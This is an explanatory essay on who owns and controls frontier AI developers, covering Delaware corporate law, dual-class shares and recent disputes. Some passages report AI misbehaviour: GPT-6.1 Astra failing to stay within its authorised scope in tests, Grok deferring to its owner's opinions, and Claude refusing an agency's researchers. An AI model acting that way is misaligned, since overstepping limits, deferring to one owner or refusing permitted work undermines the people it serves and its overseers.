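# Who owns and who controls the companies building transformative AI, and what it means for the public

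## What is the difference between owning an AI company and controlling it?

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, trains AI models at or near the most capable level available. People in the field call them frontier developers. Owning part of such a company means having a claim on its profits and value. Controlling it means having the power to choose its directors or otherwise settle its major decisions. A person can own a large part of a company without controlling it, or control it while owning very little.

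The gap between owning a company and controlling it exists in many large companies, but it matters more in AI because the effects reach people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic made this argument when explaining its own governance, using the term externalities for the costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people outside it. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain over terms, and Anthropic thought AI might create externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks and economic disruption to large gains in health. Anthropic was also promoting its own solution, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its sincerity. If AI became transformative, meaning capable enough to change the economy or the distribution of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, whoever decided when to release a model would be deciding for a great many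 people who own no shares. Shares have become easier to buy. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive now expects a listing in 2027, as Garfinkle reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

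### From shareholders to the people who train a model

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the central provision of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Other states' rules differ in detail, but according to the law casebook on Open Casebook, every state has an equivalent provision.

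Shareholders are at the top of the chain of control but make few decisions directly. They elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove any director, with or without a reason. They also vote on a short list of large matters: changes to the charter, mergers, the sale of all or nearly all the company's assets, and dissolution. The board ordinarily proposes these, and the shareholders accept or reject them. Shareholders can't instruct the directors to build a model, delay one or spend less on chips. But a majority shareholder can replace directors who won't listen, and because directors know this, it can influence them without a vote.

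Replacing directors can be slow, though. A charter may divide the board into three groups whose terms end in successive years. Shareholders can then remove a director early only for cause, unless the charter says otherwise. Someone who bought most of the votes in such a company would normally need two annual elections to replace most of the board.

The directors act by majority vote at a meeting. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of those four can carry a decision, unless the charter or bylaws set a higher bar. The board can approve a budget or a contract for computing power, and it can hire and dismiss the chief executive. It could require its own approval for every model release or leave releases entirely to the executives, since the Delaware Code leaves officers' titles and duties to the bylaws and board resolutions. The chief executive and the other officers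 hire and manage the staff, who collect the data and train, test and deploy the models. Employees can object or resign, but their jobs give them no vote on any of these decisions.

Suppose a company's testers find that a newly trained model is good at writing software for breaking into computers. The testers can report what they found. The chief executive can release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The board can overrule the chief executive if someone has told it about the finding. Shareholders can't directly do anything about the model, and it may have been in use for months by the next annual board election. A single shareholder with most of the votes can act faster, because directors who can lose their seats at any time have good reason to listen to that shareholder.

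### Money and votes

A share ordinarily carries both economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights entitle the holder to a portion of any dividend, and of whatever remains after debts if someone buys the company or it closes. Voting rights let the holder vote on directors and on other matters put to shareholders. In a company with one kind of share, a person who owns 1% of the shares has 1% of both. But the law allows companies to separate these rights, and Anthropic has issued some shares with a full economic claim and no votes, and others with votes and no economic claim.

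Even when owners keep the whole bundle of rights, they may not control the company. The classic work on the subject is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. Shares in the largest American companies of their day were spread among so many people that no owner had much influence over management. An investor with a thousandth of the shares who spends months studying the company and campaigning for better directors does all the work and gets a thousandth of the benefit. Most shareholders therefore sign over their votes to whomever management proposes, so the managers in effect choose the board that is supposed to supervise them. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership and control.

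They also described other routes to control, including legal devices that give a minority owner most of the votes. That part of the book is more useful for understanding companies whose founders are still in charge. A determined investor can defeat managers who rely on scattered shareholders by buying enough shares or persuading enough of the other shareholders, but neither method works against founders who hold a majority of the votes.

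### What directors owe, and to whom

If shareholders can't run the company and often can't organise to choose who does, their remaining protection is the directors' legal duties. According to Delaware's guide, *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own, and care means becoming properly informed before deciding. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to the business decisions of directors who have met both duties, so a shareholder can't win a case merely by showing that a decision lost money. The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes directors as agents for the stockholders, but unlike ordinary agents, directors don't take instructions.

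The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026) states that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may weigh other groups' interests only as far as doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic treated the question of whether directors may put the public ahead of shareholders as open to debate, but observed that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors are under pressure to favor stockholders either way. In practice a board can often justify caution as good for shareholders, because a dangerous product brings lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and lost customers. That is harder to do when the harm would fall on strangers and never affect the company's finances.

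Delaware has offered a different form since 2013. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in the charter. On its face this is a duty. The rest of the statute turns it into something closer to a permission:

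- Directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public purpose, or in the effects of the company's conduct.
- A director satisfies the balancing requirement if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".
- A director without a conflict who fails to balance has not, for that reason alone, acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the charter says so. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty.
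- The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but to its stockholders. It need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and only if together they own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Two per cent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion at its offering price, whereas about 24,000 shares at $83 each would reach $2 million. A listing therefore lets many more investors sue. Someone without shares who is harmed by a model still has to rely on whatever other claims the law allows, such as a suit over a defective product.

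The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for company disputes, first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a private benefit corporation that needed money borrowed it from two existing investors, whose ownership would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% once they converted the debt into shares. Other stockholders sued the special committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. The court held that directors of a benefit corporation can't have that as their sole aim. It applied the protection for informed and disinterested directors and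 dismissed the claims.

Simmerman and colleagues read the decision as giving such boards significant protection and flexibility. They have some stake in the form's success, since Simmerman is one of the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, as he discloses with Morley and Berger in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Still, their reading fits the statute. The plaintiffs were investors who mainly complained about the sale process and their own financial interests. Nobody had yet won a Delaware ruling that directors gave too little weight to the public, and the test is so lenient that it is hard to see who would. The form lets directors act for the public but doesn't compel them to, and whoever holds the votes still chooses the directors.

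### How a small owner can hold most of the votes

The most common way to separate voting power from economic ownership is a dual-class share structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Founders keep the shares with many votes and sell shares with one vote each to the public. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's structure with precedents from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times.

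The arithmetic is short. Say the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of their shares carries *k* votes. Everyone else owns the remaining 1 − *f*, with one vote per share. The founders then have *kf* votes out of a total of *kf* + 1 − *f*, so

founders' share of the votes = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

They hold exactly half the votes when *kf* = 1 − *f*, or *f* = 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, they need 1/11 of the equity, or 9.1%. With twenty, they need 1/21, or 4.8%.

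| Founders' share of the equity | Votes with 1 vote per share | Votes with 10 per share | Votes with 20 per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 71.4% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 52.6% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |

Shares with extra votes may not keep founders in control if the company has to raise money, because selling new shares reduces the founders' fraction of the equity. Founders who own 20% of the equity, with ten votes a share, have a comfortable majority of the votes. If the company doubles its number of shares by selling ordinary ones, the founders' stake falls to 10% and they barely have a majority. If it doubles the number again, they lose their majority. Training frontier models takes a lot of capital, so this is a practical problem for anyone who wants to keep control of an AI company.

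A share can also carry a fixed percentage of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before listing, describes a single share that has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and no economic rights. The share belongs to a company that Anthropic's founders set up. Its number of votes changes to keep the percentage fixed. If all the other shares together have 1,000 votes, it has about 1,004, and if they have a million, it has about 1,004,000. Selling new stock therefore cannot dilute it, and its holders could in principle sell every other share they own and keep the same say while it exists. The formula above does not apply here, because *f* can be zero.

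Under the Delaware Code, a company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, separately from votes on general matters. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. If the class elects most of the board, its holders choose the body that runs the company, however the other shareholders vote. A large percentage of the votes may therefore give less control than it seems to, depending on which directors those votes elect.

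Supporters of such arrangements say they protect a long-term mission from impatient investors, and Anthropic makes this argument for its own. The drawback is that nobody outside can correct the people in charge if they are wrong or if they change.

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one person, group or entity has more than 50% of the voting power, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. Such a company may exempt itself from the requirements to have a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, according to a notice from the SEC (2009), the US securities regulator. Independent directors are, roughly, those without a job at the company or close ties to it. The pay committee normally decides what the chief executive earns, and the nominating committee picks the candidates for the board, so the exemption covers the two committees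 where outsiders could most easily constrain an executive. The audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still meet the usual requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *EGC Corporate Governance Practices* (2018).

The exemption is optional, and Anthropic uses it. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Reuters attributes the company's controlled status to the trust that elects most of its board, not to the founders' 50.1%.

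## Which decisions about AI do the people in control make?

The people who choose a frontier developer's directors, and the executives those directors appoint, decide what to train and how fast, whether and when to release a model, who gets its strongest capabilities, what it says or refuses, which military and police uses to allow, and which of their own safety promises to keep. All of these decisions came up publicly in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders could usually react to a decision, but only the US government had much chance of changing one in advance.

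### Training speed and the promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own conduct as its models became more dangerous. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes the original design in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined levels of capability and, for each level, the safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. If it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

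On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 without that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company wanted to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version relies more on published risk reports and provides for outside reviewers.

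The executive had a point, because if several companies are close behind, one company's pause delays a dangerous capability only briefly and may hand the lead to someone less careful. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, so it could have foreseen this reason for dropping it. Anthropic withdrew the promise because stopping had become too great a sacrifice, which is when such a promise matters most.

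Nobody outside Anthropic could have prevented the change. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary in its announcement, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. GovAI notes that frameworks like this one have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which gives governments some hold over the frameworks, although the companies still write them.

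That left the speed of training to each company's management. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. According to the reporter Andrew Moran, he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Amodei had the authority to slow only his own company.

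### Release and access

OpenAI classed its model GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, the first time it had given a model that rating on its own risk scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, which makes it less useful to criminals and to security staff outside the testing group.

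Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision was cautious and probably costly, but the public learned of it from a newspaper. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders would have known about the test results only if someone at the company had disclosed them.

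Anthropic had faced a similar choice with its cybersecurity model Mythos. It announced on 7 April 2026 that it would provide the model for defensive work, after briefing senior US officials. Some of the organisations in its pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts had used the model to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories, in 12 days, which used to take a larger team several months.

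Restricting a tool like this is reasonable, because whoever can find a flaw quickly may also be able to exploit it quickly. But someone then has to choose which organisations get access first, and those organisations get a head start over the rest. US government security teams can now use a newer version, Mythos 5.2, if they pass Anthropic's checks. The government had enough influence to negotiate for access, unlike a small hospital running vulnerable software.

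### What the chatbot says

A chatbot's developer gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to every conversation. Editing it can take minutes, and the edit can reach every user at once. The best-known examples of such edits involve Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on the social network X.

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It admitted that someone had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't disclose what had happened to the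 staff involved. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This time it promised more checks and published the prompts.

Two months later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed that line on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the changes seemed to have encouraged toxic output. He added that language models don't precisely understand their prompts. xAI may therefore not have wanted the result of its instruction.

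xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users found that it sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, whose votes give him control of xAI, before answering contentious questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and watched it search for Musk's posts about it. Willison thought this was probably unintended. xAI said that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model looked for what the company or Musk had written, and the company changed the model's instructions. xAI's explanation isn't very comforting, since it means a model can end up deferring to its owner without anyone ordering it to.

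In all three cases xAI backed down within days, but only after users noticed the faults and journalists wrote about them. This pressure worked because the faults were crude. A slight, consistent slant from training would be much harder to spot, and publishing the system prompt wouldn't reveal it.

### Military use and surveillance

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved an outsider with real power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal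 autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and Anthropic believed that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its weaker scaling policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered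 every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March, under two statutes.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a statute that Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The evidence she cited included an email that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

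On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that a supplier's conduct matters under this law regardless of its motives. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

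The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered what seems to be the same episode and given it little weight, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Her account is more detailed, but the appeals court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, which is an easier test for the government to pass.

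On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

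Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, though other agencies may use it. The department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In an interview on 20 November, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors who built products on Claude now face legal risk and disruption over a negotiation they weren't part of.

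The government could punish Anthropic but hadn't made it give up the two limits. However, the limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had to trust the department to follow them because it couldn't see the department's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered.

Hegseth objected publicly that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide the fate of the armed forces. That is a serious argument, and it would be a strong one if only one company supplied a capable model. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and a government with other vendors can still carry out its policy. The argument gets stronger if those vendors refuse too. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous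 weapons. OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. The people a surveillance programme would watch have a stake in both companies' terms but no vote on them. As long as their protection consists of contract terms, whoever next controls either company could negotiate it away.

### Why owners can gain from a release that harms everyone else

Several of these decisions were cautious, but the owners' financial interests don't always favor caution. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims, or taxpayers, bear the rest. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

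Suppose a release would gain a company $30 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The company is worth $1.5 trillion, which is roughly Anthropic's value at its offering price, counting shares promised but not yet issued. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. The release therefore has an expected net gain of $15 billion for the owners, but an expected net loss of $70 billion for the owners and the public combined.

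More generally, the owners benefit if the chance of disaster is below the gain divided by the company's value (2% in this example). The owners and the public together benefit only if that chance is below the gain divided by the harm (0.3%).

| Chance of disaster | Owners' expected result | Expected result for owners and public together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$28.5 billion | +$20 billion |
| 0.3% | +$25.5 billion | 0 |
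| 1% | +$15 billion | −$70 billion |
| 2% | 0 | −$170 billion |
| 3% | −$15 billion | −$270 billion |

When the chance of an unprecedented disaster is between 0.3% and 2%, owners and the public want different things. The company estimates that chance, but nobody can do so accurately enough to tell 0.3% from 2%.

The sums leave out benefits to customers. A model that helps to cure a disease may be worth far more to patients than to its maker, and if such benefits exceeded $70 billion, releasing it would be right even at a 1% risk. The example shows that owners' profits are a poor guide to whether a release is worth the risk, because other people bear most of the harm and receive many of the benefits. It doesn't prove that owners release too much.

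The usual reply is that companies want to protect their reputations, and this does deter moderate harms. A 10% chance of a scandal that wipes out a quarter of the company's value costs the owners $37.5 billion in expectation, enough to stop the release even if hardly anyone gets hurt. But the owners in the example already lose everything, so a ruined reputation can't cost them more. Concern for reputation may therefore make companies more careful about embarrassment than about catastrophe. The fear of embarrassment has limits too. Less than a year after Grok's worst week, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its listing, though this is weak evidence because investors were also buying a rocket company.

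Lawsuits for damages have the same limit, since victims can't collect more than the company has. A court order that stops a company in advance avoids this limit, but judges would have to be willing to act on a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. Moran mentions a suit by advocacy groups alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and OpenAI called the attorney general's suit unfair.

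A better reply is that controllers care about more than profit. In the example, outsiders bear $8.5 trillion of the harm, or $85 billion in expectation, so a controller who gave outsiders' losses only about 18% of the weight of the owners' money would hold the model back. Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon is evidence that some controllers accept costs. The company told Judge Lin that the government's measures, if she let them take effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", and the government offered no evidence against this. For comparison, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year.

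But a controller who cares about the public may still release because they expect a rival to do something equally dangerous soon. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pause. Controllers may also want things that other shareholders don't get, such as fame or being first. At a 3% chance of disaster, the owners lose $15 billion on average by releasing, and a founder with 2% of the equity bears $300 million of that. Someone very rich might accept that loss to be first, particularly if extra votes keep the other shareholders from objecting.

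The last reply concerns investors who own a slice of the whole market, often through index funds, whom economists and lawyers call universal owners. Madison Condon, a law professor, argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors have a financial reason to press companies to cut carbon emissions, because climate change damages the rest of their portfolios. Similarly, they would expect to lose more than they gained from the release if more than $1.5 trillion of the $8.5 trillion fell on other companies they owned, which could easily happen in a disaster on that scale.

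Share prices don't reflect everything, though. Deaths in a poor country, or the loss of a political freedom, may hardly affect an investor's portfolio. Universal owners also own chipmakers and other companies that profit from fast releases, and they seldom vote against management even where their votes could count. At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes all the others on general matters, so an index fund that thought a release too dangerous for its savers couldn't win a vote about it. The fund couldn't sell the shares either, because it has to hold what is in its index.

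## Who controls Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers?

Founders hold most of the votes at three of the five large American technology groups that train their own AI models. The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, have no controlling shareholder. The table also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which have unusual arrangements, and two leading Chinese developers.

| Developer | Largest owners and their equity | Who holds most votes | Who elects the board | Listed? | Date of figures |
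|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page, about 6%; Sergey Brin, 5.9% | Page and Brin together, 52.7% | Shareholders, so Page and Brin if they agree | Yes | April 2026 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 13.5% | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Shareholders, so Zuckerberg | Yes | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Vanguard, about 9%; BlackRock, about 7% | Nobody | Shareholders | Yes | 2025 |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, about 9%; Vanguard, about 8% | Nobody | Shareholders | Yes | 2025 |
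| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, about 40%, or 46% with shares he hasn't yet earned | Musk, 82.3% | Musk | Yes, since June 2026 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%; OpenAI Foundation, about 26% | The Foundation, on choosing directors | The Foundation | No | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, roughly 9% or more each; seven co-founders, just under 2% each | The co-founders jointly, 50.1% on general matters | Long-Term Benefit Trust, four of seven directors | Yes, since November 2026 | November 2026 |
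| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, about 84% | Liang | Liang | No | Early 2025 |
| Alibaba | No owner with a large stake | Nobody | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Yes | 2025 |

Some of the equity figures are estimates. The Tech Portal reported that Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offering price, when the company's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. Lichtenberg estimated that each co-founder held about 240 million shares. OpenAI has sold new shares since its October 2025 restructuring, so both stakes listed in its row have shrunk. The Microsoft and Amazon percentages are rounded.

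### Google's two founders and Meta's one

Google belongs to Alphabet, which has three classes of shares. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes each and don't trade, and insiders own nearly all of them. Class C shares trade but have no votes. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April. The largest outside holder listed, the fund manager BlackRock, had 2.5%. All ten directors stand for election every year and need a majority, so Page and Brin can choose the whole board if they agree.

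The founders' share of the equity is much smaller than their share of the votes, and it is harder to find because Alphabet's ownership table leaves out the Class C shares. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a notice of shares Brin gave away in February, lists his holdings. He had about 360 million Class C shares, roughly one for each of his Class B shares, which makes his stake 5.9% of the company. Google created Class C in 2014 by giving every shareholder one new share for each old one. If Page has kept his, he owns about 6.4%, and together they have a majority of the votes with roughly 12% of the equity.

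The dual-class formula assumes that every share can vote, so at Alphabet it applies only to Classes A and B, not to the nonvoting Class C. Class B makes up 12.55% of the A and B shares and carries ten votes per share, which gives it 1.255 / (1.255 + 0.8745), or 58.9%, of the votes. The share counts give the same result. Page and Brin own about nine-tenths of Class B, which accounts for their 52.7% of the votes.

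The non-voting Class C shares keep Page and Brin above half of the votes. If each Class C share carried one vote, they would have at most about 42%. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which dilutes the founders' wealth but not their control. In June 2026 it sold about $18 billion of new shares, half of them non-voting, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. The sale reduced Class B's share of the votes only to 58.8%, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). That day a Class A share closed at $361.85 and a Class C share at $358.39. Investors were paying only about 1% more for a share with a vote, which is not surprising when the founders hold a majority.

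Their majority is thin, though. Class B shares turn into Class A shares when the holder sells them, so the founders lose ten votes for each share they sell, while the buyer gets only one. Based on the April share counts, Page and Brin would fall below half of the votes if they sold about 71 million of their 748 million Class B shares.

Other shareholders have tried to end the arrangement. A proposal to move to one vote per share got 31.1% of the vote at the June 2026 meeting. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from securities filings, estimated that support would have been about 96% without the Class B votes. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so the analysis assumed that all Class B votes were cast with the board. Even if only the directors and executives had voted their Class B shares, support among everyone else would still have been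 above 80%.

Four other proposals on the same ballot asked for reports on water use, misinformation and the data Alphabet uses to train AI, and for the board's audit committee to oversee AI. All four failed, and would have failed even without the Class B votes. The most popular, on training data, got 12.2%, or an estimated 37.6% without Class B. Equal voting would have given control of Alphabet to its other investors, but those investors had just rejected even modest requests for information about AI. This is a reason to doubt that shareholder democracy would make AI companies more careful.

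Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, can win a majority vote of shareholders without anyone else's agreement. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal that put his votes at more than 61%. His high-vote shares carry ten votes each, and Meta has no non-voting shares in circulation, so his share of the equity can be calculated from his share of the votes. If *v* is his share of the votes and *k* is the number of votes per high-vote share, his share of the equity is *v* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*v*). For 61% and ten votes this comes to 0.61 / 4.51, or 13.5%. This closely matches the attendance figures that Meta (2026) published after its May meeting, which imply about 2.54 billion shares in all, of which the 342 million high-vote shares are 13.5%.

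The proposal to give each Meta share one vote got 26.5% of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg held about two-thirds of the votes at the meeting, so if he voted against it, at least 78% of the other votes must have been in favour. He was re-elected with 93.6%.

### Musk's hold on SpaceX

xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation with the same ten-to-one arrangement as Meta, plus several extra protections for Elon Musk. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares took up their option to buy more. They took it up in full, as SpaceX (2026) announced afterwards. News reports often give about 85%, a figure that is close to the prospectus's total when it counts shares Musk could get by exercising options.

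Musk has about 46% of SpaceX's shares if the total includes 1.3 billion that he holds subject to conditions, and about 40% if it doesn't. To earn 1 billion of the conditional shares, he must found a permanent colony on Mars with a million inhabitants, and SpaceX must reach a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion. The rest depend on further market values and on data centres away from Earth supplying 100 terawatts of computing a year. He may never earn any of these shares, but he can already vote them all. Without them, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

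Musk's votes would be enough to elect every director, but the charter also gives holders of Class B, the ten-vote shares, the right to elect 51% of the board by themselves, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of nine, they would elect five directors, and all the voting shareholders together would elect the other four. The Class B holders keep this right as long as any Class B shares exist, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain entities the charter permits.

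Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. He has more than nine-tenths of them, so nobody can dismiss him unless he votes for it. Everyone else together owns fewer than 480 million Class B shares, so Musk could sell every share he has earned and still choose most of the board with his conditional shares, though he would lose those if he left the company. In principle, he could control SpaceX while owning none of it outright, but nothing suggests that he plans to do this.

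Class B shares normally lose their extra votes when they change hands, but the charter makes exceptions for transfers to family members and for estate planning. After Musk's death, his heirs could therefore control a frontier AI developer without having founded or run one.

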